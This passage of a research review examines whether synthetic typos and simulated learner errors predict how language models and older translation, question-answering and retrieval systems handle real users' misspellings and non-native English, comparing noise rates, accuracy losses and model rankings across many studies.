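| Spelling by the sounds of a first language | 0.75 |
| Spelling errors at Cook's frequencies | 0.49 |
| Learner phrasing with spelling errors | 0.44 |
| Learner phrasing alone | 0.18 |

Spelling errors clearly mattered more than clumsy phrasing. For one of the four instructions, the correlation for phrasing was −0.67, so some learner versions worked better than the original. The choice of instruction made more difference than most realistic errors. Often the translation itself hardly changed, and the score fell because the model added explanations or repeated the source text, both of which a person would ignore.

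The findings apply to short, conventional instructions, which give a learner few chances to make mistakes. They don't show that models would perform equally well with clumsy phrasing in a long question or in the text to be translated. Schmidtová and colleagues used generated errors partly because real examples are hard to find, and they acknowledge that some of these may be less realistic.

Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, built a much larger dataset, FABLE, with longer and more varied requests. They collected real Chinese requests to chatbots, mostly for help with writing, and had a language model, Qwen3-32B, translate them into English at different levels of fluency. The model wrote all 190,911 English prompts in the dataset.

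Each translation follows a profile with a level from 1 to 4 on five scales from a standard marking scheme for learners' essays:

- Content: how relevant and well developed the ideas are
- Organization: how clearly the ideas follow one another
- Vocabulary: how varied and well chosen the words are
- Language Use: how correct the grammar and sentence structure are
- Mechanics: spelling, punctuation, capital letters and layout

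One prompt at the lowest level on all five begins *Your foreign friend want to introduce Chinese food to classmate* and calls for a reply email with an *intoduction* to Chinese food. In a more fluent version, the friend *is going to introduce Chinese cuisine to classmates*.

Zhou and colleagues gave 5,000 of these prompts to 34 models and had another model grade the responses from 1 to 5. They used a regression to estimate the effect of each fluency scale with the others held constant, leaving out Organization because it varied too closely with the rest. On each of the remaining four scales, one more point of fluency was associated with a response score 0.04 to 0.14 points higher. Going from the lowest level to the highest on one scale would therefore add about 0.1 to 0.4 points. By comparison, a tenfold increase in model size was associated with a gain of about 0.21 points.

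Content and Mechanics had the largest effects on response quality, ahead of Vocabulary and Language Use, so spelling and punctuation mattered more than word choice. This agrees with Schmidtová and colleagues' result but fits poorly with FABLE's conclusion that the gap comes less from surface mistakes than from higher-level qualities of the prompts.

Another result, on the style of the responses, supports that conclusion better. Models did not copy misspellings from the prompt, but when a prompt had weak vocabulary or organisation, the response tended to have the same weaknesses. So a learner who asks for help with an email may get one that is correctly spelled but plain or poorly organised. This part of the analysis covered only three models.

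The effect of Content is the hardest to interpret. At level 1, the translator's instructions called for ideas that are "vague, off-topic, or insufficient to evaluate". Someone with poor English may still know exactly what they want, so vagueness is not simply a lack of fluency. Also, the grading model received a fluent reference translation of the request instead of the altered prompt, so the tested model could lose marks for not addressing a detail that was missing from its prompt.

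The available checks do not point to a large loss of this kind. People rated the meaning of 100 translations at 4.13 out of 5 on average, and translations with lower Content levels did not score worse. However, the average covers all levels, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that individual translations may have changed in meaning.

A second analysis compared pairs of prompts with similar meanings. Higher scores for Content, Vocabulary and Mechanics were again associated with better responses, but higher grammar scores were associated with slightly worse ones. The grading model's scores correlated moderately with people's (0.55). The overall link between fluency and response quality therefore looks more reliable than the ranking of the scales.

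### Evidence from real learners

According to Zhou and colleagues, *Native Design Bias* (Reusens and colleagues, 2025) found that models perform significantly differently on prompts from native and non-native writers of English. This agrees with the direction of the simulated results, but it doesn't show that the simulated losses are the right size. Zhou and colleagues also object that such studies usually treat fluency as one property and use benchmark questions rather than everyday requests.

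In one test, Yin and colleagues used sentences written by learners. They took about 12,500 sentence pairs from NUCLE, each with a student's one-word error in one version and its correction in the other. They hid the nearby words one at a time and measured how much the error lowered BERT's probability for each one. In *the financial burden of these group of people*, the error *these* lowered the probability of *group* by 0.41 but that of the next word by only 0.02.

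The harm was generally concentrated on the words most closely tied to the error. This may be why scattered errors changed so few of BERT's answers when Yin and colleagues sampled them at random. But users don't ask models to predict hidden words, so these pairs can't confirm the losses on the simulated benchmarks.

Zhou and colleagues also checked FABLE's scales against real learners' writing. They had a language model mark 656 texts by learners whose level was known, and the average marks correlated with the levels at 0.47. The scales therefore measure something related to real proficiency, but a prompt with an average mark of 2 does not necessarily resemble the writing of any particular group of learners.

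It would be fairly easy to check the simulators more directly by running Bryant and colleagues' automatic classifier on pairs of clean and simulated sentences and on a learner corpus, then comparing how often each type of error appears. Neither Trans-EnV nor FABLE reports such a comparison, so we don't know whether their simulated text contains, for example, too many missing articles and too few wrong prepositions.

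### What replacing single words cannot produce

Some learner errors are within reach of a program that swaps one word for another. It can write *in* for *on*, *car* for *cars* or, with the help of word embeddings, *give* for *provide*. But several common traits of learners' English are impossible for it to produce:

- missing words, as in *he is teacher*
- unnecessary words, as in *a good advice* or *discuss about the plan*
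- wrong word order, as in *I like very much coffee*
- phrases carried over whole from another language, such as *I have 20 years* for *I am 20 years old*
- simpler sentences that avoid a difficult construction, such as two short statements in place of a relative clause
- weak connections between sentences, or ideas in a confusing order

Even several word swaps may not be enough to reproduce the phrase about age. Replacing *am* with *have* in *I am 20 years old* gives *I have 20 years old*, and the writer also has to delete *old* to get *I have 20 years*.

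Nearest-neighbour substitution also cannot delete or insert articles, because its table of fixed replacements has no entry for the absence of a word. Learners leave out *the* in one place and add it in another, often in the same text. Yin and colleagues' program can reproduce both errors because its confusion set for articles includes the option of no article.

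## How much noise is realistic, and how does the damage grow with it?

A simulator can produce the right kinds of errors but far too many of them. Wu and colleagues replaced 25% of the words in their test paragraphs, Zhao and colleagues added typos at rates of 10%, 40% and 70%, and some tests alter every word. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) instructs a language model to imitate a careless typist who makes typos in about one word in five. Finished writing rarely contains that many errors, although uncorrected typing can come close.

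### Error rates before and after correction

Typists fix most of their errors before a chatbot receives the text. In the trial of *KeySense*, 12 people mistyped and then corrected 3.2% of their words on an ordinary touchscreen keyboard and 4.6% on the new one. Another 0.85% and 1.20% of the words, respectively, were still wrong, so the typists corrected about four-fifths of their errors.

*Brain-to-Text Decoding* (2025), which reconstructs what people type from their brain activity, did not let participants correct anything. They got 3.9% of keystrokes wrong, and 65% of their sentences contained an error. A rate per keystroke looks much smaller than the same rate per word. If each keystroke goes wrong with probability p, independently of the others, the probability that a word of n letters contains an error is

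1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For p = 0.039, this means that 18% of five-letter words contain at least one error. The true share would be lower if errors cluster in the same words. A test rate of 10% or 20% is therefore plausible for raw typing, but much too high for text that people have checked.

Some people leave in more errors than others. *Exploring the Impact of Word Prediction Assistive Features on Smartphone Keyboards* (2024) found that blind users left 3.2% of characters wrong on a standard keyboard and 2.4% with word prediction. The word prediction feature read out each word, which made errors easier to notice. By the same formula, 15% and 11% of their five-letter words would contain an error. The table compares these figures with rates from the learner and examination essays.

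| Writing | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Touchscreen typing, after corrections | Wrong words | 0.85% to 1.20% |
| Timed examination essays | Misspelled words | 2.74% |
| Student essays in NUCLE | Words with any kind of error | About 6% |
| Texts by beginners in English | Errors of any kind per 100 tokens | 15.6 |
| Blind phone users, after corrections | Wrong characters | 2.4% to 3.2% |
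| Typing without corrections | Wrong keystrokes | 3.9% |

Even the beginners made fewer errors than a test introduces when it alters 25% of words, and many of their errors were in grammar rather than spelling.

### Real and simulated messages to chatbots

Few studies have counted errors in real chatbot conversations. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) uses about 1,000 English conversations from two public collections of chatbot logs. In each, the user sent at least four messages about a single task. Seven simulated users attempted the same tasks, and a rule-based grammar checker counted likely errors in the real and simulated users' messages. One simulator, UserLM, is a model trained to write like a chatbot user. The others are general models playing either "a human user" or a character invented for the task.

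| User | Words per conversation | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Real people | 150 | 9.17 |
| UserLM | 90 | 10.77 |
| GPT-5.2, generic user | 659 | 9.91 |
| GPT-5.2, invented character | 2,102 | 6.52 |
| GPT-4o-mini, generic user | 418 | 2.06 |
| GPT-4o-mini, invented character | 524 | 2.95 |
| Gemma 3, generic user | 309 | 2.00 |
| Gemma 3, invented character | 412 | 1.98 |

The results table gives no unit for the error rate. If the figures are errors per 100 words, GPT-5.2 acting as a generic user made errors at a rate close to that of real people. If they are errors per conversation, real people made about 6 errors per 100 words and GPT-5.2 only 1.5. Errors per conversation is the more likely unit, because the paper elsewhere labels what appears to be the same quantity as a number of errors.

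GPT-5.2's errors were also distributed differently across conversations. Liu, Yun and colleagues measured how far the error figures of individual conversations would have to move, on average, to match the real distribution. For GPT-5.2 as a generic user, this distance was 4.02, although its average error figure was only 0.74 above the real one. UserLM's distance was smaller, at 1.87, but its training data came from one of the two collections used in the comparison.

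A grammar checker's count also includes much more than typos. *WildKey* (2021), which describes a keyboard for collecting typing data, warns that spelling checkers overestimate errors in free text because people abbreviate words and repeat letters for emphasis. In *VicSim* (2025), a study of simulated users who report incidents by chat, fewer than 6% of real users' messages were free of errors. The most common error was in punctuation, usually a missing full stop at the end. More than 88% of the messages from language models without special training had no errors. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), an experiment in which people and AI agents chatted without knowing who was human, suggests that such clean spelling could reveal that a participant is an AI.

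*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 simulators with real users but deliberately set aside surface features such as spelling. The best estimate of misspellings in messages may therefore still be the rate in examination essays. Real users in the chatbot logs wrote about 21 words per message, so at the essay rate they would misspell roughly one word every two messages. A test rate of 25% means about five errors in every message, and 70% means about 15.

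### How accuracy falls as typos increase

*Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* (Hu, Segura and colleagues, 2026) used HIVE, a program that imitates typing and dictation, to measure how different noise rates affect five models with roughly 7 to 14 billion parameters. The six benchmarks were three sets of school arithmetic problems, one set of programming tasks and two sets of multiple-choice questions. Each supplied 200 questions, except the programming benchmark, which has 164. Each test ran five times with different random choices.

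HIVE makes six kinds of typing edit, including random letters as a control that imitates no human error. It does not change numbers, answer options or answer-format instructions. The table shows the loss of accuracy in percentage points when HIVE edited a fixed share of the words. The averages in the last four rows are calculated from the results for each benchmark.

| Edit | Example | Loss on GSM8K | Average loss |
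|---|---|---|---|
| Random letter | *paper* → *pazer* | 5.1 | 3.6 |
| Neighbouring key | *paper* → *paoer* | 4.2 | 3.1 |
| Swapped letters | *sheets* → *sehets* | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Extra letter from a neighbouring key | *pad* → *pasd* | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Repeated letter | *paper* → *papper* | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Missing space | *a week* → *aweek* | 1.0 | 0.4 |

Replacing a letter with one from a neighbouring key lowered the score by 3.07 points, and replacing it with a random letter lowered it by 3.61. The difference was statistically significant but amounts to about one question in 200. Whether the edit removed a letter mattered more, since the four edits that lowered the score least all keep every letter of the original.

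Hu and colleagues then varied the share of altered words from 6% to 100%, using two of the models and three benchmarks. Accuracy stayed flat until about 12% of the words contained an error, then fell. With an error in every word, the two models lost 30.5 and 39.7 points on GSM8K. If real typos follow the same curve, the misspellings in most finished writing would do these models little harm, while tests that alter 25%, 40% or 70% of words measure damage that few users would cause.

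Errors also did more harm when they were concentrated in fewer words. Making three edits to each of 20% of the words did about twice as much harm as making one edit to each of 50%, although the totals were similar (60 and 50 edits per 100 words). A reader can guess *paper* from *paoer*, but hardly from *oaoet*, which has three wrong letters.

### What typos do to tokens

Hu and colleagues explain the damage through changes in tokens, the units that a model processes. A common word is often a single token, but a misspelling can split it into several. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) gives the example of *young*, a single token that becomes *you* and *neg* when misspelled as *youneg*. The table shows this effect in a short phrase and adds a version with a spoken filler, assuming that *um* is one token.

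| Text | Tokens | Original tokens that survive | New tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| a young swan | a / young / swan | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| a youneg swan | a / you / neg / swan | 2 of 3 | 2 of 4 |
| a young um swan | a / young / um / swan | 3 of 3 | 1 of 4 |

Across 18 kinds of change to the text, the share of original tokens that survived correlated at 0.79 with the change in accuracy, while the share of new tokens correlated at only −0.28. Losing original tokens therefore seems to do more harm than adding new ones.

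However, most of the 18 changes imitate speech or dictation. The most harmful one shortens the question, leaving only 52.1% of its tokens, and can also rearrange or remove information. The correlation was slightly higher without this case (0.82), but other rewrites also change the question's wording and structure, so the correlation can't show how much of the harm comes from the lost tokens.

In *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, Jain, Day and Can (2026) changed the tokens without changing any letters, for example by giving a model *probable* as *prob* and *able* instead of as one token. Models usually still understood the task, although their answers sometimes changed. This suggests that a model can partly make up for a missing token if the letters are intact.

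The kind of fragment also matters. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.3 70B on 100 GSM8K questions with 10% of the words altered. The model scored 95% on clean text, 91% with simulated scanning errors, which confuse similar-looking characters, and 79% with swapped letters, even though the scanning errors broke up more tokens. Zhu and colleagues suggest that scanning errors leave fragments the model has often seen before.

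### Answers that change without any typos

Hu and colleagues also ran the unchanged questions twice, and 7.5% of the answers changed between right and wrong, even though the models always chose the most likely next token. Computers round numbers slightly differently depending on how they group their calculations, and a tiny difference can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model chooses. The rest of the answer may then change too.

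In a test of 200 questions, 7.5% is 15 answers. A tester who counted only the answers that went from right to wrong might find seven or eight, and blame the typos for all of them. Subtracting the answers that went from wrong to right removes this bias, but chance still affects the result. If each change is independent and equally likely in either direction, the standard deviation of the net change is

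√(0.075 / 200) ≈ 0.019, or 1.9 points.

A drop of two points could therefore easily appear without any typos. HIVE's averages are more reliable because each one covers about 29,000 answers, which reduces this source of error to about 0.2 points. Mibayashi and Ohshima found a loss of 0.4 points for Japanese homophone errors, based on about 4,200 answers. If their models were equally unstable, rerunning the clean questions would often produce a difference of that size.

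### A study with much larger losses

Zhu and colleagues found that accuracy fell even at low noise rates. They tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 1,000 questions from each of four benchmarks, and made one edit in each word they altered. The table shows the models' average accuracy on GSM8K.

| Altered words | Neighbouring keys | Swapped letters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 68.6% |
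| 5% | 61.9% | 54.9% |
| 10% | 55.7% | 44.4% |
| 20% | 38.2% | 23.3% |
| 30% | 19.1% | 11.2% |

Errors in 30% of the words did more harm here than errors in every word did in HIVE. Both studies include Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, so the choice of models is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

This is probably partly because HIVE protects numbers and Zhu and colleagues did not. When swapped letters or digits affected a number, 77% of previously correct answers became wrong, compared with 33% otherwise. Some of these "wrong" answers may be correct solutions to the altered problem.

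Other results fit this explanation. Zhao and colleagues also protected numbers, and the Qwen models' arithmetic accuracy fell only from about 40% to about 27% at a typo rate of 70%. In the tests that combined learner English with typos, GPT-5.2 lost 5.8 points at the same typo rate with numbers protected. Zhu and colleagues did not protect numbers, and the newer GPT-5.4 lost 15 points when they swapped letters in 10% of the words.

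The location of a typo matters for other words too. In another experiment, Zhu and colleagues used arithmetic problems with irrelevant sentences added. Swapping letters in the relevant part lowered scores by 21.0 points, compared with 2.5 points for an irrelevant sentence of equal length. A few typos may therefore do no harm if they aren't in important words, but as the rate rises, an important word is more likely to contain one.

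Numbers can't explain all the losses, however. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical common sense, Gemma 2 9B fell from 84.3% to 67.3% with neighbouring-key errors in 10% of the words. Results for a single model also varied widely within the study. At the same rate, neighbouring-key errors lowered Llama 3.1 8B's GSM8K score by 18.0 points in the main test, 5.2 points in a control experiment with 500 questions and 38 points in another with 100. The steep decline in the table is therefore less certain than its large sample suggests.

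### Whether extra reasoning helps

Some models can reason at length before they answer, which might help them recognise misspelled words. Hu and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-8B on 164 GSM8K questions. Without extra reasoning, random letters lowered the score by 7.3 points and neighbouring keys lowered it by 6.8. With extra reasoning, random letters caused no measurable loss and neighbouring keys lowered the score by 1.8 points.

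Zhu and colleagues found the opposite with GPT-5.4. The table shows its average accuracy on four benchmarks when 10% of the words contained an error.

| Setting | Clean | Neighbouring keys | Swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra reasoning | 90.8% | 81.5% | 85.8% |
| High reasoning effort | 90.5% | 75.8% | 81.8% |

They suggest that a longer chain of reasoning carries an early misreading through more steps. In arithmetic, reasoning also can't recover a number that a typo has changed. But the largest difference was on HellaSwag, where a model picks the most likely continuation of a text. Neighbouring-key errors lowered scores there by 6 points without extra reasoning and by 23 points with it.

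With only 100 questions per benchmark, chance may explain part of the difference. Without extra reasoning, for example, GPT-5.4 scored three points higher on HellaSwag with swapped letters than on clean text. The two studies together do not settle whether reasoning protects a model against typos.

GPT-5.4 is the most recent model in these studies, and no study tested the strongest models of late 2026. HIVE's flat stretch up to 12% comes from two small models, and Hu and colleagues warn against applying the size of the losses they measured to the best commercial assistants. Larger models often lose less to typos. At a typo rate of 10%, Zhao and colleagues found that the smallest Gemma model lost 9.9% of its clean score and the largest lost 3.7%, although the Qwen models showed no such trend. The strongest current models may therefore tolerate more typos than the two in HIVE, but no one has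 measured how many.

### Comparing tests at different rates

If a tester uses different noise rates for synthetic and natural errors, the result may reflect the rates more than the kinds of error. The scores Zhao and colleagues report for Gemma 3 4B show how large this effect can be on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another.

| Noise rate | Random edits | Recorded human typos |
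|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56.3% | 57.7% |
| 40% | 48.8% | 50.2% |
| 70% | 40.7% | 38.8% |

At equal rates of 10% or 40%, random edits did about 1.4 points more harm than human typos. A tester who compared random edits at 40% with human typos at 10% would conclude that synthetic noise is worse by almost 9 points. With the rates swapped, natural noise would look worse by 6 points. Belinkov and Bisk's early study of translation systems compared synthetic and natural noise at unequal rates.

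The same stated noise rate can mean different things in different papers. Zhu and colleagues count the share of altered words and make one edit in each. MulTypo counts typos instead, and two can fall in the same word. HIVE calculates its rate only over the words it is allowed to change. To isolate the effect of realism, a tester would have to match the share of altered words, the number of edits in each word and the treatment of numbers.

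## Does robustness to synthetic noise predict robustness to natural noise?

A developer who tests a model on synthetic noise usually wants to know how it will cope with real users' errors. The test can help in three ways, and each needs its own evidence:

- It can estimate how much accuracy real errors will cost, if the average drops on synthetic and natural noise are close.
- It can show which of several models copes best, if both kinds of noise put the models in the same order.
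- It can supply training material, if a model trained on synthetic noise improves on natural noise.

A common measure of how well two rankings agree is Kendall's τ (tau). It counts the pairs of models that both tests put in the same order (C) and the pairs on which they disagree (D):

τ = (C − D) / (C + D).

τ is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when they are opposite. Four models make six pairs, so if the rankings disagree about one pair, τ is (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67. Most values of τ below were calculated from published scores, not reported in the papers.

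A tester can rank models by their scores on noisy text or by how many points they lose when noise is added. The size of the drop is a better measure of robustness, because the noisy score depends heavily on how good the model was without noise.

### Early translation systems

The best-known comparison is *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation* (Belinkov and Bisk, 2017), which tested systems that translated TED talks into English from French, German and Czech. Its synthetic noise included swapped letters (*nosie* for *noise*), completely scrambled words (*iones*) and letters replaced by ones from neighbouring keys (*noide*).

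For natural noise, they built tables of recorded errors. The French errors came from Wikipedia corrections, the Czech ones from essays by non-native speakers, and the German ones from both kinds of source. If a word had an entry in the table, a program replaced it with one of its recorded errors, chosen at random.

The table gives BLEU scores for a French system that builds each word's representation from its letters. Each row shows a version trained on different text.

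| Training text | Clean | Swapped letters | Scrambled words | Neighbouring keys | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 42.5 | 10.5 | 1.7 | 8.3 | 17.4 |
| Neighbouring keys | 38.5 | 10.6 | 1.1 | 38.9 | 16.9 |
| Scrambled words and neighbouring keys | 39.2 | 38.9 | 39.1 | 38.2 | 18.7 |
| Natural errors | 28.8 | 12.5 | 1.0 | 6.6 | 36.0 |
| All three | 37.0 | 36.9 | 36.6 | 35.3 | 31.8 |

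Training on scrambled words and keyboard typos made the system almost immune to both, but raised its score on natural errors by only 1.3 points. Training on natural errors raised that score by 18.6 points. Belinkov and Bisk concluded that natural noise is very different from synthetic noise.

They examined about 40 of the German errors to see how natural noise differs from synthetic noise. About 34% were spelled the way the word sounds, such as *Trozdem* for *Trotzdem*, and 32% were missing letters, such as *erfaren* for *erfahren*. None of their synthetic edits removed a letter or spelled a word the way it sounds.

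The drops are hard to compare because the keyboard typos and complete scrambling altered every word, while the natural errors altered only about 40% of the French and German words and half of the Czech ones. The other words had no entry in the tables. The French system lost 34 points to keyboard typos and 25 to natural errors, but this doesn't show that one keyboard typo does more harm than one natural error.

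The "natural" errors were also only partly natural, because the program had copied them into sentences where nobody had made them.

The success of training on natural errors is also less impressive than it looks, because the training and test errors came from the same tables. The German system trained this way had to some extent learned the table. It scored 34.6 on text with natural errors but only 25.8 on clean text, probably because the program had replaced every word that had an entry, so the system had never seen those words spelled correctly.

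These systems learned to handle the kind of noise they were trained on, but little of that robustness transferred even to other kinds of synthetic noise. For example, the French system trained on keyboard typos scored 10.6 on swapped letters, almost the same as the system trained on clean text.

Belinkov and Bisk tested three systems on German and Czech. The systems ranked in the same order on keyboard typos and natural errors in German, but in opposite orders in Czech, where they scored 7.1, 2.9 and 1.4 on keyboard typos and 10.2, 11.4 and 11.9 on natural errors. However, the Czech scores on natural errors are close together, and the system that did best on those errors was also the best on clean text.

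### Adding missing letters to the training noise

Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*, reported the opposite result for training. They left 60% of the words in the training text clean and added four types of typo to the rest: a missing letter, an extra letter, a wrong letter or two swapped letters. Each type affected 10% of the words. They generated new typos each time the system saw a sentence. For the test, they inserted natural errors from the same kinds of sources that Belinkov and Bisk had used. The table shows the results for German.

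| Words with a natural error | Trained on clean text | Trained with synthetic noise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.2 | 33.5 |
| 2.4% | 32.7 | 33.0 |
| 9.7% | 27.9 | 31.3 |
| 39.4% | 12.5 | 23.3 |

At the highest error rate, training with synthetic noise recovered half of the points lost in German, 28% in French and 21% in Czech. The benefit was much smaller at realistic rates. With errors in 2.4% of the words, close to the misspelling rate in timed examination essays, the German score rose by only 0.2 points, because the errors had lowered it only slightly.

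Karpukhin and colleagues then left out one kind of edit at a time and tested the German systems again at the highest error rate.

| Edits in the training text | Score on natural errors |
|---|---|
| None | 12.5 |
| All four | 23.3 |
| All except missing letters | 15.0 |
| All except extra letters | 18.8 |
| All except wrong letters | 20.2 |
| All except swapped letters | 23.1 |

Without missing letters in the training noise, the gain fell from 10.9 points to 2.5. This is close to the 1.6 points that Belinkov and Bisk's German system gained from training on scrambled words and keyboard typos, neither of which changes a word's length. The two papers' results may therefore agree better than their titles suggest. Karpukhin and colleagues think that missing and extra letters help because they shift the rest of the word, which forces the system to recognise groups of letters in unexpected positions.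 Missing letters also made up almost a third of the German errors in the earlier sample, so the new training noise was more like the noise in the test.

Missing letters may not explain the whole difference. Karpukhin and colleagues also used a newer type of system and kept most of the training words clean, whereas Belinkov and Bisk altered every word they could.

The improvement did not extend to ordinary social media posts. On a collection of Reddit posts, training with synthetic noise changed the score from 21.1 to 20.6 for English to French and from 23.6 to 24.1 for French to English. Much of the difficulty in these posts comes from new words, emoticons and deliberate short forms such as *catho* for *catholique*, which random typos do not resemble. Spelling errors are not especially common in them.

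### Text that people wrote with the errors in it

When a program inserts recorded errors into clean sentences, the result is still a substitute for naturally noisy text. Náplava, Popel and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Model Robustness to User-generated Noisy Texts*, tested a translation system on 2,223 Czech sentences that users had typed into a translation website. Each sentence came with a human-corrected version and a human reference translation into English.

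The training noise came from KaziText, their corpus-based error generator. It reproduces eight kinds of error, including missing accents, wrong capital letters, misspellings, wrong endings, punctuation and word order. It has a separate error profile for each group of writers. Czech school pupils made errors in 5.8% of tokens, people in web discussions in 15.6%, and learners of Czech in 22.1%. A tester can raise or lower a profile's overall error rate while keeping its mixture of errors.

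| System | Users' original sentences | Corrected sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on clean text | 43.3 | 50.9 |
| Trained with KaziText's errors | 47.0 | 50.5 |
| Trained on clean text, with automatic correction first | 44.1 | 50.4 |

The users' errors lowered the clean-trained system's score by 7.6 points. Training with KaziText's errors recovered 3.7 of those points, nearly half, and lowered the score on corrected text by only 0.4. This is stronger evidence than the earlier experiments provide, because the test kept the errors in the sentences where people had made them. The three systems also ranked in the same order on KaziText's errors as on the users' sentences. But this is one system in one language, and Náplava and colleagues did not train a version on random letters for comparison, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from real error statistics.

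The other main finding from Náplava and colleagues suggests that the error statistics may not matter much. Scores fell roughly in a straight line as the share of altered tokens rose to 30%, and the slope was similar for groups of writers with different mixtures of errors. They concluded that the amount of noise matters far more than the mixture. However, the same generator produced all the mixtures, so they may have resembled one another more than any of them resembles real writing. The kind of error clearly mattered in some tasks. Capitalization errors were especially harmful when a system had to find names, and removing all the Czech accents lowered the translation system's score by about ten points.

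Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025), in *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, also used text that people had written. They replaced paragraphs from reading-comprehension benchmarks with later versions from Wikipedia's edit history, as long as the answers were still in the text. Many of these edits correct or expand an article, so only some of them are natural noise in the sense of unintended errors.

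The edits barely affected sixteen older models, including versions of BERT. The largest loss was about 3% of a model's F1 score, on the answerable questions of one benchmark. Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro then collected the edits that had made such models fail and tested newer language models on them. GPT-4o lost 7.8% of its score on one set and 6.2% on another, and Falcon-7B lost 28.3% on the second. These figures overestimate the effect of ordinary edits, because the tests used only edits that had already caused failures.

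Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro also retrained six of the older models. Training on natural edits reduced the relative loss of one model, DeBERTa, from 15.2% to 11.2%. Training on synthetic noise, of which they tried 13 kinds, also helped, sometimes more than training on natural edits. They note that this differs from what Belinkov and Bisk found. But part of the gain may come from how they built the test. It used questions that the original models had got wrong, and a retrained model may get some of them right simply because it makes different mistakes.

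### The same questions with simulated and real errors

Ravichander, Dalmia and colleagues (2021) make the clearest side-by-side comparison in *NoiseQA*. They added noise to 1,190 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs and left the paragraphs clean. For simulated typos, each word had a 25% chance of having a letter replaced by one from a neighbouring key. For real typos, three people retyped the questions without seeing what they were typing. One question became *Wjat has a Lsma determined yo do?* in the simulated version and *WHat has a Lama determied to do?* in the real one.

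| Model | Clean F1 | Simulated typos | Real typos | Drop, simulated | Drop, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 72.0 | 57.8 | 68.3 | 14.2 | 3.6 |
| BiDAF with ELMo | 75.4 | 63.8 | 73.3 | 11.6 | 2.1 |
| BERT | 84.7 | 73.6 | 81.8 | 11.0 | 2.8 |
| RoBERTa | 84.4 | 77.0 | 83.4 | 7.4 | 1.0 |

The simulated typos lowered scores by an average of 11.1 points and the real ones by 2.4. Ravichander and colleagues attribute this difference to the amount of noise, since the simulation altered about 25% of the words and the typists only about 9%. If the drop were proportional to the share of altered words, the simulation would have lowered scores by about 4.0 points at the typists' rate. That is still more than 2.4, so the kind of error may matter too. The simulation always replaced a letter, while the typists also made milder errors, such as the second capital in *WHat*.

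The models ranked in the same order by F1 score on synthetic and natural typos. Ravichander and colleagues conclude that synthetic noise can stand in for natural noise when a developer is choosing a model. BERT and BiDAF with ELMo swap places when the models are ranked by how much their F1 score dropped, giving a Kendall's τ of 0.67 between the two rankings. The gaps between these two models are small, so the swap could be due to chance.

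The same paper compares simulated and real noise from two other sources. For speech, a speech recogniser transcribed each question as read aloud by a synthetic voice (simulated) or a person (real). For translation, the simulated noise came from machine-translating each English question into German and back. The real noise came from machine-translating professional translators' German versions into English.

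| Source of errors | Average drop, simulated | Average drop, real | τ by score | τ by drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing | 11.1 | 2.4 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Speech recognition | 5.3 | 13.9 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Translation | 4.6 | 4.1 | 1.00 | 0.33 |

Simulations made typing noise look almost five times as harmful as it was, and speech recognition noise less than half as harmful as it was. A developer who relied on them would worry more about typing, although speech recognition did more harm. Synthetic voices are easier to transcribe than human ones. The recogniser got 17% of the words wrong with the synthetic voice and 31% with the human speakers.

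The perfect agreement by score is weaker evidence than it seems. The two BERT models were about nine points or more ahead of the other two on clean text, and no noise in the study was strong enough to close that gap. The agreement between the drops is also partly due to chance, because both of a model's drops are measured from the same clean score. If a model does well on the clean questions by luck, both drops look larger.

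Training on synthetic noise helped BERT more with transcripts of real speech than with real typos. When Ravichander and colleagues retrained BERT on a mixture of clean questions and questions with simulated typos, its score rose by 4.4 points on simulated typos but by only 0.4 on real ones. Training on simulated speech transcripts raised its score on transcripts of real speech by 8.8 points, half of what BERT had lost on them.

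Punctuation probably accounts for much of the difference. Adding a question mark to each real transcript was enough to raise BERT's score by 6.5 points. Speech recognisers usually omit punctuation whether a person or a machine is speaking, so the simulation reproduced the omission that caused much of the drop in scores. Missing letters may have played a similar role in the training noise that Karpukhin and colleagues used.

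The study also allows a rough comparison of errors inserted from a table with errors made in retyping. When a program put recorded misspellings from Wikipedia's list into questions, BERT lost 6.1 points, compared with 2.8 points on the retyped questions. But every question in the first test contained an error, while only 51.6% of the retyped questions differed from the original. If BERT lost nothing on the unchanged questions, it lost about 5.5 points on the changed ones. Inserting errors out of context may therefore make little difference for these short questions, although the two tests used different sets of questions.

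### Misspelled search queries

*CharacterBERT and Self-Teaching for Improving the Robustness of Dense Retrievers* (Zhuang and Zuccon, 2022) compares natural typos with synthetic ones. For the natural typos, it uses 60 misspelled queries from the logs of the search engine AOL, together with corrected versions. The synthetic typos are in queries from a standard benchmark, in which a program put one typo into one word.

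Most of the tested systems were dense retrievers, which turn queries and passages into lists of numbers and find the passages whose numbers are closest to the query's. Some used BERT and others CharacterBERT, which represents each word using its letters. Zhuang and Zuccon trained some of them on queries with simulated typos. In a variant called self-teaching, the retriever also learns to score passages for a misspelled query as it does for the correctly spelled one. BM25 is an older method that matches words.

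The scores below run from 0 to 1 and measure how well the top ten results are ordered by relevance. The simulated-typo test uses 43 benchmark queries, each with ten different typos, one at a time.

| System | Benchmark query | With simulated typo | Corrected real query | With real typo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CharacterBERT, self-teaching | 0.643 | 0.519 | 0.706 | 0.473 |
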